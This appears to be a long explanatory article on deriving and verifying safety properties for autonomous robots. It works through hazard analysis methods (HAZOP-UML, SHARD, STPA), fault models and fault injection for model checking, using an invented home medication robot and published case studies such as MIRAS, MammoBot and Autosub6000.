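# Deriving and verifying safety properties of autonomous agents from hazards and fault models: the home care robot

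## Hazards, faults, properties and a robot that manages medication

Formal verification uses mathematics to establish that a computer system has a stated property. In model checking, its most automatic form, a tool takes a model of the system and a property written in logic, and searches every behaviour the model allows. It either guarantees that they all satisfy the property or returns a counterexample, a behaviour that violates it. Textbooks usually write the property as φ. In *Towards Deriving Verification Properties* (2019), Michael Winikoff, a computer scientist who studies software agents, asked "where does φ come from?", because the literature on formal methods tends to assume that the property has already been supplied. His question was prompted by a 2014 study of a messaging system, in which Savas Konur and colleagues wrote that the choice of properties "remains a problem with all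 formal analysis techniques".

A model checker cannot detect that a property is missing. If nobody asks whether a medication robot might hand out the evening tablets in the morning, the robot can pass every check and still harm someone. Published standards do not solve this problem. ISO 13482 (2014) sets safety requirements for personal care robots, but Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues concluded in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) that nobody could yet turn written standards into formal specifications for a checking tool, and that most standards contain little or nothing about autonomy and uncertainty.

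One answer to Winikoff's question is to start by working out how the system could hurt someone, then describe the faults that lead to that harm, write properties that exclude it, and check the system against those properties.

### The example robot

An invented robot that manages one patient's medicines at home illustrates these steps. It has a prescription record, a clock, a dispenser that releases tablets, a camera with software that classifies a dose as taken or not taken, a voice for reminders and a data link to a carer. The record's two entries are 5 mg of drug A, due at 08:00, and 10 mg of drug B, due at 20:00. People outside the robot write the record and fill the dispenser. Winikoff's own example was a robot with broader duties, which also reminds an elderly person to eat and drink, and alerts medical authorities when necessary.

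### Medication robots in homes in 2025 and 2026

Most machines that hand out medicine in homes are stationary dispensers, which Finland has used for years. According to Melkas, Judl and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainability of Digital Home Care and Health Care Services*, a care worker fills the device for one or two weeks, and it releases each dose on time. It raises an alarm if the client leaves a dose untaken or somebody tries to break in, and it alerts a care worker to disturbances such as a power cut. In the region of Päijät-Häme, 257 people had such a device in 2022, or 15.3% of home care clients, and the service aimed to replace one or more staff visits. Ostrobothnia's public care authority, Pohjanmaan hyvinvointialue, counted about 300 users in *Kotihoidon asiakkaan voinnin seurantaan uusi työkalu* (2026), where it also announced a six-month trial of dispensers that measure pulse and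 breathing by video. The manufacturer Evondos (2026) placed the first unit of a new model in a home in the same region on 2 November 2026. The company says it supports more than 50,000 people and operates in eight European countries.

Similar devices are in use elsewhere. *Medication Dispensing Patterns Among Individuals With Serious Mental Illness*, a cohort study, covers Medherent, a wall-mounted dispenser. Pharmacy staff load it with 14 to 30 days' supply, and the user has a two-hour window for each dose. In Wales, Bridgend's council has found money to continue a pilot of a digital dispensing device, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Digital dispensing device pilot helps participants remain in their own homes* (2026).

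The product most similar to the constructed robot is the HomeCare System, a dispenser from the American company HiDO Technologies. It recognises the patient's face, releases the dose, records video of the patient taking it and alerts carers. Basapur, Gellman and colleagues tested it with 35 pairs of patient and carer in *A Comprehensive Self-Medication Management System to Reduce Medication Errors* (2026). Every pair obtained at least one dose, but the team recorded two critical errors, which kept the device from dispensing correctly or at all, and 17 lesser ones. The sessions were supervised in a clinic and the doses were vitamin C that nobody swallowed, so the study is far better evidence about ease of use than about months of unsupervised use at home. The company's chief executive also co-wrote the paper. UC Davis lists a 12-month randomised trial with 120 participants, but it is not yet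 accepting patients.

Robots that move or converse have so far done less with the medicine itself. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* (2026), describes a wheeled robot, Stretch 4, that reminds a man with dementia to take his medicine in his New Hampshire flat. The model costs nearly $30,000 and can also help to read the fine print on a prescription bottle. In *Assist-As-Needed* (2025), Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues programmed the humanoid robot Pepper to lead a person to the pill bottle, prompt each step and then ask for confirmation that the person has taken the dose. They tested it in a laboratory with healthy adults and people involved in dementia care, before any trial with patients. UTMB (2026), a medical university in Texas, is recruiting older adults to use ElliQ, a tabletop companion that gives reminders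 and checks on their wellbeing.

It is uncertain how much the dispensers help. *Systematic Review of Effects of Medication Dispenser Use by Home-Dwelling Older Adults* (Salmensuu, Hyttinen-Huotari and colleagues, 2025) examined 25 studies and found no strong evidence of benefit for any outcome, but moderate evidence for lower blood pressure and better HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. The review's searches ended in April 2022, before the newest devices appeared.

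### From a jammed dispenser to an untreated patient

Engineers who work on dependable systems distinguish between failures, errors and faults, words that are used interchangeably in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error.

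Suppose a tablet of drug A jams in the dispenser's outlet at 08:00. The jam is a fault. The motor still signals a completed turn, so the robot logs "drug A issued". This false entry is an error. Because of it, the robot neither tries again nor contacts the carer, and no dose arrives. The missed dose is a failure, which anyone in the room could observe. The harm is that the patient goes untreated.

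The sequence from fault to error to failure can stop early. A rough edge in the outlet may stay dormant, as Avižienis and colleagues call it, until a tablet catches on it. Many errors never become visible outside the system. For example, if the robot compares its log with the camera's result and finds that the patient took nothing, it can correct the entry and call the carer while there is still time. A system can also fail while meeting its specification if the specification describes the function badly. If a doctor stops drug A on Tuesday and nobody required the robot to check for prescription changes, it will still release the tablet on Wednesday, as specified.

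A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under certain conditions in its surroundings. In this case the hazard is that drug A is overdue while the log shows it as issued. Whether harm follows depends on conditions outside the robot, such as whether the patient remembers the tablet herself, whether the carer visits, and how long the patient can safely go without the drug. An empty compartment could produce the same hazard as a jam, so hazards and faults are listed separately.

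The second of these documents is the fault model, an explicit description of which faults can occur, when, in what combinations and with what immediate effect. An entry for the example might state that the dispenser can jam on any turn, a jam keeps the tablet inside, the motor still reports success, and a jam never coincides with a camera fault. The last clause is an assumption, and a proof that relies on it no longer holds if both devices fail together.

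### Checking a formula on four states

To check such things mechanically, engineers need a language for behaviour over time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes sequences of states. In each state, simple statements such as "a dose is due" are true or false. The temporal operator □ means "in this state and every later one", ◇ means "in this state or some later one", and ○ means "in the next state". The arrow → means "if … then" and is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false.

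Let *due* mean that drug A is due and the robot has not yet offered it, and let *offered* mean that the robot is holding the dose out to the patient. The formula

□(due → ◇offered)

then requires that whenever the dose is due, the robot offers it at that moment or later. Here is one morning in four states. LTL formulas describe endless sequences, so the fourth state repeats for ever.

| State | Time | due | offered | ◇offered | due → ◇offered |
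|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 07:59 | false | false | true | true |
| 2 | 08:00 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | 08:01 | true | false | true | true |
| 4 | 08:02 | false | true | true | true |

The offer in state 4 makes ◇offered true in all four states, because each either is state 4 or comes before it. The last column is therefore true throughout, and the formula holds. If the dispenser jams instead, *due* stays true and *offered* stays false forever from state 4. A dose is then due from state 2 onwards that the robot never offers, so the formula fails. A model checker would return this second sequence as a counterexample, with a few opening steps followed by a loop in which nothing changes. Designers can use it as a diagnosis because it shows how the robot got stuck.

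The checker can find that route only if the model contains it. If the dispenser in the model never jams, the formula may hold in every behaviour. The proof would be correct but of little use to the patient, because a real dispenser can jam.

The model must also represent the program that makes the robot's decisions, which in the example is a BDI agent. A BDI agent chooses actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are stored statements about the world, such as "it is 08:00" or "drug A has not gone out today". Its desires are goals, here that the patient receives each prescribed dose. An intention is a goal the program has committed to, with a plan for reaching it: release the tablet, speak a reminder, read the camera's result, and message the carer if the patient has taken nothing. Fisher and colleagues, who call such software a rational agent, use these terms only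 where they help people understand a system, and ascribing a goal to a thermostat would not.

This helps verification because an engineer can inspect the reasons for an action as well as the action. Fisher and colleagues contrast a car that breaks the speed limit because it has a false belief about the limit with one that does so because it believes speeding is the best way to avoid an accident. The robot with the false log entry resembles the first car. Given what it has stored, its decision to do nothing more about drug A is right, so better decision rules would not have helped the patient.

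### Two meanings of safety

In engineering, safety is freedom from unacceptable harm. Avižienis and colleagues define it as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. In logic, a safety property is a type of formula which states that nothing bad ever happens, where "bad" is whatever the formula excludes. Any behaviour that violates it does so at a definite point, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. "The robot never releases drug B in the morning" is a safety property because releasing one tablet of B at 08:00 is enough to violate it. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens. No finite stretch of behaviour can violate it, because the good thing may still happen later.

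By this test □(due → ◇offered) is a liveness property, although its purpose is to protect the patient. In state 3 of the table the robot has offered nothing, but this does not violate the formula, and it still would not if the robot had offered nothing by noon or a week later. An engineer who collected only safety properties in the logical sense could therefore approve a robot that stays switched off, which never releases the wrong drug but leaves the patient untreated. Conversely, "the robot never speaks before 07:00" is a safety property in logic, but it may concern only sleep.

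Adding a deadline turns an "eventually" property into a safety property in the logical sense. Suppose the property is "The robot offers every due dose within 30 minutes". If a dose due at 08:00 has not been offered by 08:30, no later action can undo the breach. Winikoff suggests the same refinement for emergencies, where a formula might require an alert within a certain time. The version with a deadline suits the patient better, since an offer made a month late satisfies "eventually". It is also easier to check with a runtime monitor, a component that checks a property while the system operates. The monitor can report a missed deadline at 08:31, but it can never report that "eventually" has failed, because the robot could still make the offer later.

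### The chain of steps

Analysts begin with a hazard analysis. They apply guide words such as "omission" or "late" to each of the robot's functions, and ask how the function could deviate from its intention and what dangerous state would result. They then write a fault model, which describes the faults that could cause those states. Next they derive properties that rule out the hazards, or, as Winikoff does, they start from a general principle such as "do not harm people" and refine it until it is specific enough to formalise. They write the properties in temporal logic and build a model of the agent and its environment, which includes the patient, the carer and the devices with their faults. The model checker searches this combined model for counterexamples, and if it finds one, the designers revisit the program, the model or the property. Where the model doesn't settle a question, they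 estimate probabilities of failure and add runtime monitors. Only the search is automatic. The earlier steps depend on human judgement, so if the analysts overlook a hazard at the start, the checker may never test for it.

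## Hazard analysis: finding how an assistive robot can cause harm

A hazard analysis starts from a description of what a system should do, who will use it and where. It lists dangerous states with their possible causes, the harm each could lead to and a severity rating, and it usually includes recommendations to the designers. Engineers can begin before any hardware exists. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual order. Engineers first do a preliminary analysis based on the initial requirements, then a functional analysis once the designers have settled the physical structure and the interfaces. Failure mode and effects analysis, which examines how individual components break, comes much later because it needs a detailed design.

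Analysts can organise a hazard analysis around the system's functions or around whatever crosses its boundary, such as signals, forces or tablets. Dogramadzi and colleagues treat the two approaches as equivalent, because a defect inside the system affects safety only if it changes how the system interacts with its surroundings. For example, the jammed tablet affects safety because it stops the dose from coming out, and the false log entry does so because it stops the robot from sending a message to the carer.

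### HAZOP-UML and a robot that helps patients stand

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the chemical industry. A team takes each parameter of a process, such as temperature or flow, and combines it with guide words such as "more" or "reverse". For example, "temperature" and "more" give "temperature too high". The team then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation, and for safeguards.

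A robot has no such obvious list of parameters. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, takes them from diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a graphical notation that software engineers use to describe systems. A use case describes one purpose the robot serves and the conditions that must hold before, during and after. A sequence diagram shows, in chronological order, the messages that a person and the robot exchange. A message can be a physical contact, such as gripping a handle. The analyst applies six guide words to each condition, and others to each message to find possible deviations in its order, timing, recipient and content. Guiochet also applies guide words to a diagram of the robot's operating modes.

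His main example is MIRAS, a motorised walking frame for elderly care centres. It helps patients stand up, walk and sit down, and it monitors their heartbeat and fatigue. The use case for standing up has nine conditions. For instance, before the robot starts, the patient must be sitting, the robot must be in front of her, and the battery must hold enough charge to lift her and help her sit down again. Applying six guide words to each condition gives 54 possible deviations for this use case.

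Each deviation has its own row in a table. The columns record a line number, the condition or message concerned, the guide word, the deviation, its effect on the use case, its effect in the real world, the severity, possible causes, safety recommendations, remarks and a hazard number. Here are the main entries from two rows about the battery condition, with each row shown as a column. The severity of the fall comes from Guiochet's separate hazard list.

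| Column | Row UC02.15 | Row UC02.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Guide word | No/none | Other than |
| Deviation | The charge is too low, but the robot starts the standing-up operation | The charge is high enough, but the robot registers it as too low |
| Effect on the use case | The robot stops partway through standing or walking | The robot refuses to start |
| Real-world effect | The patient loses her balance or falls | The patient is confused |
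| Severity | Severe | None |
| Possible causes | Hardware or software failure; specification error | Hardware or software failure; specification error |
| Recommendation | Work out the worst-case power consumption beforehand; use the lower bound of the charge estimate | None |
| Hazard | HN6: fall through imbalance caused by the robot | None |

According to a remark beside the first row, if the robot stops while the patient is standing up, she will most probably fall back onto the seat.

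The rating "none" in the second row depends on the confused patient staying in her chair. If she urgently needs the toilet, she may try to stand without help. A mistaken refusal by a medication robot is worse, because the patient misses a dose, so applying this rating to that robot would be a serious error.

Guiochet lists the fall as a hazard. By the definition used so far, the fall is the harm, and the hazard is the state just before it, in which a patient is half standing and leaning on a robot that is about to lose power. He acknowledges that the standard definition of a hazard, a "potential source of harm", is fuzzy enough to fit either a cause or a consequence. The choice matters for verification because a robot can check its charge before it lifts anyone but cannot fully control whether a person falls. Designers can therefore hope to guarantee a property about the earlier state.

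A postdoctoral researcher carried out the MIRAS analysis, another member of the laboratory revised it, and robotics and medical experts discussed the results. The researcher considered 317 deviations of the 45 conditions, found a meaningful interpretation for 134 and made recommendations for 72. The 52 messages yielded another 676 deviations, with 163 interpretations and 85 recommendations. The work took less than half a person-month. It identified 16 hazards, far fewer than the number of deviations, because many deviations lead to the same harm. A fall due to imbalance caused by the robot appeared 51 times in the use cases and 37 times in the sequence diagrams.

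Guiochet compared the list with an earlier preliminary hazard analysis by a safety analyst and robotics experts in a workshop, which had identified eight of the 16 hazards. The eight that HAZOP-UML added include a fall with a late alarm or none, and a robot that keeps moving because it fails to switch to safe mode. Frequent false alarms emerged only from the sequence diagrams, and the risk of the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency only from the use cases. The diagram of operating modes revealed no hazard that the others had missed. The comparison is encouraging, but both lists came from desk exercises, and Guiochet reports no check of either against incidents in use.

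### SHARD and the 08:00 dose

SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), from the University of York, adapts HAZOP to computer systems. The analyst treats each function as a service and asks how its delivery could go wrong. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) restates SHARD's five guide words for robots. "Omission" means the robot does not perform the service when somebody needs it, and "commission" means it performs the service without a valid trigger. "Early" and "late" can refer to the clock or to the order of events. "Value" covers wrong data and wrong physical output, such as excessive force.

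The next table applies these words to the service "issue the 08:00 dose", which should release 5 mg of drug A once, at 08:00. The severity levels come from the same study. "High" means a credible path to patient harm, "medium" a condition that could become unsafe if nobody deals with it, "low" a contained problem, and "annoyance" a delay or frustration. The ratings assume that drug A treats a serious condition, that a double dose is dangerous and that the patient can tolerate a delay of a few hours.

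| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Effect | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The robot issues no tablet | A tablet jams in the outlet while the motor reports a completed turn | The patient goes untreated, and the log shows the dose as issued | High |
| Commission | The robot issues a second tablet of drug A | The camera's software classifies a dose as not taken although the patient has swallowed it | The patient takes a double dose | High |
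| Early | The robot issues the tablet at 05:00 | The clock runs three hours fast after a power cut | The tablet lies in the tray while the patient sleeps, and someone else may take it | Medium |
| Late | The robot issues the tablet at 11:00 | A power cut stops the robot for three hours | Treatment starts three hours late | Medium |
| Value | The robot issues 10 mg of drug B | The carer put drug B in drug A's compartment | The patient takes the evening drug in the morning and misses drug A | High |

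Each row shows only one of several causes. The robot also omits a dose if it has wrongly recorded the dose as taken or if the compartment is empty. The analyst does the same for every other service, such as reading the camera's result or messaging the carer. Omitting a message removes the main safeguard against the failure in the first row, even though it looks minor on its own.

The failure in the last row is the hardest for the robot to detect. A version of SHARD that Dogramadzi and colleagues describe splits "value" into two guide words, "coarse" for a value that is not legal and "subtle" for one that is legal but wrong. A simple range check would stop a command to issue 500 mg, but not one to issue 10 mg of drug B, which is a genuine entry in the prescription record. In the last row, the software's values are correct and it opens drug A's compartment as it should, but the wrong tablet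 is inside. To catch this, the designers would need a camera that recognises tablets or a second person who checks the filling.

### STPA and accidents without a broken part

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, starts from how a system is controlled rather than from a deviation of one service, as the table still does. The analyst describes the system as a set of controllers, including people, that issue commands and receive feedback. Stefanakos and colleagues explain that the aim is to catch accidents in which every component works as designed but the components interact unsafely.

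For the medication robot, the analyst first draws these loops. The robot's program commands the dispenser and receives the motor's signal and the camera's result. The carer fills the compartments, and the doctor changes the record. The analyst then looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would be dangerous in a certain context. A command can be unsafe because the controller fails to give it when needed, gives it when harmful, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time. One unsafe control action is "the robot releases drug A when the patient has already taken it this morning".

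Next the analyst works out scenarios that could cause this action, especially those involving missing feedback or false assumptions about the state of the system. Suppose the carer visits at 07:40 and gives the patient a tablet from a spare packet, and nobody tells the robot. At 08:00 its record shows a dose due and none taken, so it releases another. The patient now has a double dose, although the dispenser, camera, clock and program all worked correctly. A SHARD analyst could find the same case under "commission", but would have to think of the carer unprompted, whereas an STPA analyst has already drawn the carer as a controller.

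In the last step, the analyst turns each scenario into a design constraint. For example, the robot might have to ask, before every release, whether anyone else has given the drug. But if the carer leaves and the patient cannot answer reliably, the robot withholds a dose that she needs. The constraint against commission has created a new cause of omission, so the analyst has to go back to the first row of the SHARD table.

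Guiochet has reservations about STPA for robots that work closely with people, because STPA has no model of the scenarios of use and he finds it unclear to describe users as controllers. The 2026 mammography study addressed part of this objection by linking its STPA to a diagram of the clinical workflow.

### MammoBot: SHARD and STPA on one robot

Their robot, MammoBot, has two arms that support patients with reduced upper-body strength during X-ray mammography. Staff cannot hold the patients themselves because of the radiation. The team has tried the research prototype on a weighted mannequin and with a colleague in front of a mock X-ray machine.

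Stefanakos and colleagues first worked out the procedure with radiographers, radiologists, roboticists and people with lived experience of impairment, including representatives of the Spinal Injuries Association, a British charity. They drew it as a flowchart, from starting the system to releasing the patient. Radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and legal experts then applied SHARD to each action and decision. For some decisions they left out "early" and "late", because a purely logical decision made at the wrong moment counts as a missing or mistaken one.

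The table covers 18 actions and decisions and lists 77 deviations. The team rated 33 high, 19 medium, 11 low and 14 as annoyances. Many of the serious ones concern an action that starts before its conditions hold, such as an arm that moves before the patient is ready or an X-ray taken before she is still. Ten of the 14 "late" deviations are annoyances, and the only two rated high are a late reaction to a fault and a late reaction to a request to stop. This pattern is specific to the task and would be a poor guide elsewhere, because a late dose of certain medicines is dangerous, whereas a mammogram that starts ten minutes late is only an annoyance.

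The team applied STPA only to people's actions and found 35 unsafe control actions, 19 of them rated high. It labelled each as the radiographer's or the patient's, and added seven common user errors that can occur at any stage, such as trusting the automation too much or misreading a status indicator. The radiographer's errors mostly concern timing, attention and interpretation, while the patient's have more to do with movement, discomfort and difficulty in communicating.

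Each method found hazards that the other did not. SHARD found technical deviations, such as a stop command that reaches only some of the motors. STPA found a radiographer who approves a planned movement without looking at its safety margins, and a patient who does not report pain because she is afraid. Both methods found the hazard of taking an X-ray before the patient is stable. Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that either method alone would probably have missed some hazards. However, the study cannot show which method is better, because the researchers deliberately excluded technical faults from the STPA, since SHARD had already covered them. It is therefore unknown how many of the 77 deviations a full STPA would have found.

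The analysis led the team to tighten all 19 of the project's original requirements and add eight. Of the final 27, the team credits 13 to SHARD alone, seven to STPA alone and seven to both. The first requirement was originally that the robot must respond to the radiographer's commands in less than a second. In the new version, the robot may carry out a command only after initialisation is complete and the patient is ready and in a valid posture, and the one-second limit applies from then on. This resembles a property that a model checker could test, but it is not yet evidence that the robot is safe, and Stefanakos and colleagues do not claim that it is. They worked from a modelled procedure and expert judgement, and they leave verification and user trials to later work.

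### When a hazard analysis is complete

No analyst can prove that a hazard list is complete. Dogramadzi and colleagues say this is because nobody can bound everything that may happen around a system during its working life. The methods can classify the logical types of hazard, but analysts have to supply the particular cases from knowledge and intuition. Guiochet also considers it impossible to demonstrate completeness formally.

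The five SHARD guide words cover nearly all the ways a single service can deviate. It can fail to happen, happen without reason, happen too early or too late, or have the wrong content. But the guide words apply only to services that somebody has listed. If the list for the medication robot leaves out "check for prescription changes", no row of the analysis will cover a failure of that check. An analyst might still think of a stopped prescription as a cause of "commission", but the method would not prompt them to.

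A team can stop when it has applied every guide word to every element, experts have confirmed the assumptions, and further rows add nothing new. The last criterion is only a weak sign that the analysis is complete. In the MIRAS use cases, the fall through imbalance came up repeatedly, but the disturbance to medical staff appeared in a single row, and an analyst who had skipped that row would not have noticed that anything was missing. Stefanakos and colleagues also warn that SHARD's findings lose much of their value if the finished system departs from the design that the team analysed, so the team should revisit the analysis after a major software update.

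Dogramadzi and colleagues summarise British law as imposing a duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which is a lower bar than finding every hazard. If someone comes to harm, the manufacturer has to show objectively that the harm was not foreseeable, that further safety measures were not reasonably practicable, or that the harm lay outside its responsibility. A systematic table helps show that the harm was not foreseeable, because it records which hazards the team considered and why it dismissed some of them.

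There is little evidence on whether two analysts would produce the same table. Guiochet notes that analysts may interpret a guide word differently, but argues that this does no harm as long as they find all the hazards. Testing this would require two analysts to work separately on the same diagrams. In his projects a second person revised the first person's work, and the MammoBot team worked as a group, so neither study measured agreement between analysts.

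Guiochet's figures suggest that analysts may work very differently. Besides MIRAS, he reports on two similar factory robots, each with its own analyst. One analyst found a meaningful interpretation for 42% of the deviations in messages, the other for 4%. Yet the second analyst's project listed more hazards, 28 against 21. The robots and their diagrams also differed, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the analysts. But the figures do show that the number of filled rows is a poor measure of how thorough an analysis has been.

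### Hazards that have nothing to do with the task

HAZOP-UML, SHARD and the MammoBot version of STPA all start from what the robot is supposed to do. A home also contains people and objects that have no part in the task and do not appear in a diagram of the robot, the patient and the carer. For example, a visiting grandchild may find the tablet in the tray, or a radiator beside the dispenser may spoil the drugs.

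Dogramadzi and colleagues call such encounters "non-mission interactions", and suggest that they may make up most of what an autonomous robot has to deal with. They criticised the published analysis of the stand-up robot because they found no hazards in it that involved anything unrelated to the robot's task, although in one mode the robot crosses the room by itself to reach a seated patient. Guiochet's later list includes a collision with a person other than the patient, but not with pets or furniture. He concedes that his diagrams also do not record conditions such as the level of light. This could matter for the medication robot every winter, when it is dark at 08:00 and the robot is more likely to misread its camera images when checking whether the patient has taken her tablet.

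Dogramadzi and colleagues propose an environmental survey as a remedy. It is a form of preliminary hazard analysis with new sets of guide words, which direct attention to features of the surroundings that are missing from the robot's task description. They developed it after an attempt to analyse a robot waiter with existing methods ran into problems, and tested it in several small trials at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in 2011 and 2012. They also point out that the gap had attracted little notice because researchers were testing personal robots in mock homes, without most of the hazards of a real one. A survey of the patient's actual home would therefore be a sensible addition to the SHARD table, although it too depends on what the surveyor thinks to look for.

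### What ISO 13482 requires

ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, lists hazards that its drafters expected to be common, so that assessors can certify a robot against standard levels of safety performance. Dogramadzi and colleagues, whose laboratory supported British participation in drafting the 2014 edition, describe its scope as non-medical. It applies to domestic service robots, physical assistants such as exoskeletons, and robots that carry people. Guiochet adds that ISO 13482 and related standards recommend conventional risk management and design measures but give no specific guidance on risk analysis techniques. A manufacturer can therefore choose HAZOP-UML, SHARD, STPA or another technique, but has to justify its choice.

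The medication robot may not fall under the standard. A machine that reminds someone to drink is a domestic service robot, but one that decides when to release a prescription drug may count as a medical device. Guiochet notes that medical robots came under the European rules for such devices, with a general risk management standard, ISO 14971, but no standard specific to robots at that time.

Neither route supplies the properties that a model checker needs, as Fisher and colleagues' verdict on written standards implies. Assessors therefore have no agreed set of formulas for checking a home assistant's decisions, and the manufacturer has to derive its own from the hazards it has found.

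## The fault model: stating what can go wrong, when and in what combination

The first row of the guide-word table lists a jammed tablet as a cause of a missed dose. Before a model checker can use this fault, someone has to decide when a jam can start, how long it lasts, whether the camera can fail at the same time, and what the robot's program can observe during the jam.

Two engineers who agree on every row of the hazard table could still get opposite results from the check if they make these decisions differently. If every jam clears after one turn, a program that turns the dispenser again will deliver the dose. If a jam lasts until somebody opens the machine, retrying will fail and the program has to call the carer. If the camera can also wrongly report the dose as taken during the jam, the program may do neither.

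### Adding faults to a model of correct behaviour

A transition system is a model made up of states and the steps between them. It has a set of states S, some of them initial, a set of actions A, and a relation T. The relation contains the step (s, a, s′) whenever action a can take the system from state s to state s′. For the medication robot, a state records the time, the tablets in each compartment, the log and so on. A fault model makes four additions:

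- fault variables f₁, …, fₙ, each of which is 1 while its fault is active and 0 otherwise
- transitions that set a fault variable to 1 or back to 0, with conditions for when they may happen
- changed effects, meaning the steps that each action can cause while a given combination of faults is active
- a limit k on simultaneous faults, written f₁ + … + fₙ ≤ k.

When *jam* = 0, the action "turn the dispenser" drops the tablet into the tray, and the motor signals a completed turn. When *jam* = 1, the tablet stays inside, but the motor sends the same signal. Every action keeps its original effect when all fault variables are 0. The extended model therefore contains all the behaviours of the correct one, so a property that holds in every behaviour of the extended model also holds for a robot without faults.

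The robot's program must not read the fault variables. If a modeller lets the program test whether *jam* is 1 before it writes to the log, the checker will verify a robot that detects every jam immediately. Nobody can build that robot with a motor that always reports success.

The limit k applies to the number of faults present at any one moment, not to the total over the whole run. With k = 1, the dispenser can jam at 08:00, the carer can free it at noon, and the camera can misread the evening dose. An error can outlast the fault that caused it, so the false log entry from the morning may still be there in the evening.

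### Injecting faults automatically

Adding all this by hand is slow and error-prone. *Combining fault injection and model checking to verify fault tolerance* (Ezekiel and Lomuscio, 2009) automates it for multi-agent systems, in which several agents act side by side, each with its own local state. The user names an agent, one of its variables and a type of fault, and a compiler turns the correct model into a faulty one for the model checker MCMAS.

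The compiler first adds an agent called the fault injector. At the start of each run, the injector either allows faults or rules them out for the whole run. If it allows them, it chooses at every clock tick whether to inject one. The compiler then rewrites the transitions of the chosen agent. The original transitions now require the injector to be idle, and new ones apply when it is active. In a new transition, the variable flips to its opposite (an inversion fault), keeps its current value (a stuck-at fault) or takes an arbitrary value (a random fault). A false "taken" reading would be an inversion fault, and a jam would be a stuck-at fault that holds the variable "tablet in tray" at "no".

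The specifications use a logic that distinguishes between a state's possible futures. A means "in every future" and E means "in at least one". G and F correspond to □ and ◇, and U means "until". The logic also has a knowledge operator, under which an agent knows a statement if it is true in every reachable state where the agent has the same local state as in the current one.

Ezekiel and Lomuscio tried the method on a small communication protocol. A sender keeps sending a bit over a channel that can lose messages, and stops when it receives an acknowledgement. The receiver stays silent until it has the bit, then acknowledges it repeatedly. The property φ is that if the sender has an acknowledgement, it knows that the receiver knows the bit. The injected fault inverts the receiver's record of whether the bit has arrived, so the receiver can acknowledge a bit it never got.

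| Formula | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AG φ | φ always holds, whatever faults occur | False |
| AG(¬fault → φ) | φ always holds in runs that rule out faults | True |
| AG(¬injected → φ) | φ holds at every moment without an active fault | False |
| ¬E(¬injected U (injected ∧ ¬AG φ)) | φ always holds from the first injection onwards | False |
| AG(injected → EF φ) | After an injection, φ holds at some point in at least one future | False |
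| AG(injected → AF φ) | After an injection, φ holds at some point in every future | False |

The one true result confirms that the altered model still contains the correct protocol. The third formula fails, which means that the damage continues after the fault has ended. Once the sender has a false acknowledgement, it stops transmitting, so the receiver never gets the bit. The medication robot's false log entry has the same effect.

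The two formulas about recovery do not require it to last. AF φ requires φ to hold at one moment, and φ may fail again at the next. For a patient, a robot that catches up on Monday and falls behind again on Tuesday has not recovered. A formula for lasting recovery would have to require φ to hold from some point on, and it would usually need the assumption that the faults stop.

### Diagnosability and the Autosub6000 submarine

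The protocol study injected a single fault into a model with a handful of variables. In *Verifying fault tolerance and self-diagnosability of an autonomous underwater vehicle*, Ezekiel, Lomuscio and colleagues applied the method to Autosub6000, a research submarine that has worked under Antarctic ice, out of contact with its ship. They translated an engineering model of the vehicle into 27 agents, including its environment and a human observer on the ship, and worked with the engineers to choose 13 faults. They also had more options for timing, since a fault could be constant, start or stop at a random moment, or depend on a particular action. The model had about 47 billion reachable states, and MCMAS checked 85 specifications on it in just under two hours.

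Some of the specifications concerned diagnosability, which is whether an agent can work out from its observations that a hidden fault has occurred. The submarine's mission control ends the mission when it enters an emergency state. MCMAS confirmed that in this state, mission control always knows that the battery is low or that one of four failures in obstacle avoidance has occurred, but does not know which of the five it is. Ezekiel and colleagues count this as a successful diagnosis.

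That is reasonable for the submarine, because mission control responds to all five in the same way. In the medication robot, if the motor reports a completed turn and the camera reports that the patient has not taken the dose, the tablet has either jammed or is lying in the tray. The program cannot distinguish the two cases. If the tablet has jammed, the patient still needs one, but if it is in the tray, releasing another puts a double dose in front of her. Messaging the carer is right in both cases, whereas an automatic retry is safe only if the designers add a sensor that detects a tablet in the tray. Whether a partial diagnosis is good enough therefore depends on whether the possible faults call for the same response.

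During verification in the submarine study, the team found bugs caused by its own oversights in modelling the vehicle, and corrected them before drawing conclusions. The five specifications presented in detail all held, which is evidence about the design as modelled. The team did not check the results against faults at sea.

### Risk factors for robots that share a workspace

A fault injector records whether a fault is active, but safety also depends on whether the resulting hazard has been detected and acted on. Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, track both in what they call a risk factor. They automatically generated a safety controller for a factory cell in which an operator works with a robot arm and a spot welder.

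One of their hazards is that the operator is close to the welding spot while the robot and welder are running. This risk factor is inactive at first and becomes active when the range finder detects the operator stepping in. The controller then stops the machines and tells the operator to leave, which makes the factor mitigated. Once the operator has left, work resumes and the factor is inactive again. If the range finder fails, which has a 5% chance in their example, the factor enters an undetected phase instead of the active one. From there, or from the active phase if the controller reacts too late, the process can reach a mishap, here an injury.

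To represent an undetected hazard, a model needs two separate conditions, one for where the operator really is and one for what the range finder reports. The medication robot's model needs the same separation between "the patient has swallowed the tablet" and "the camera reports the dose as taken".

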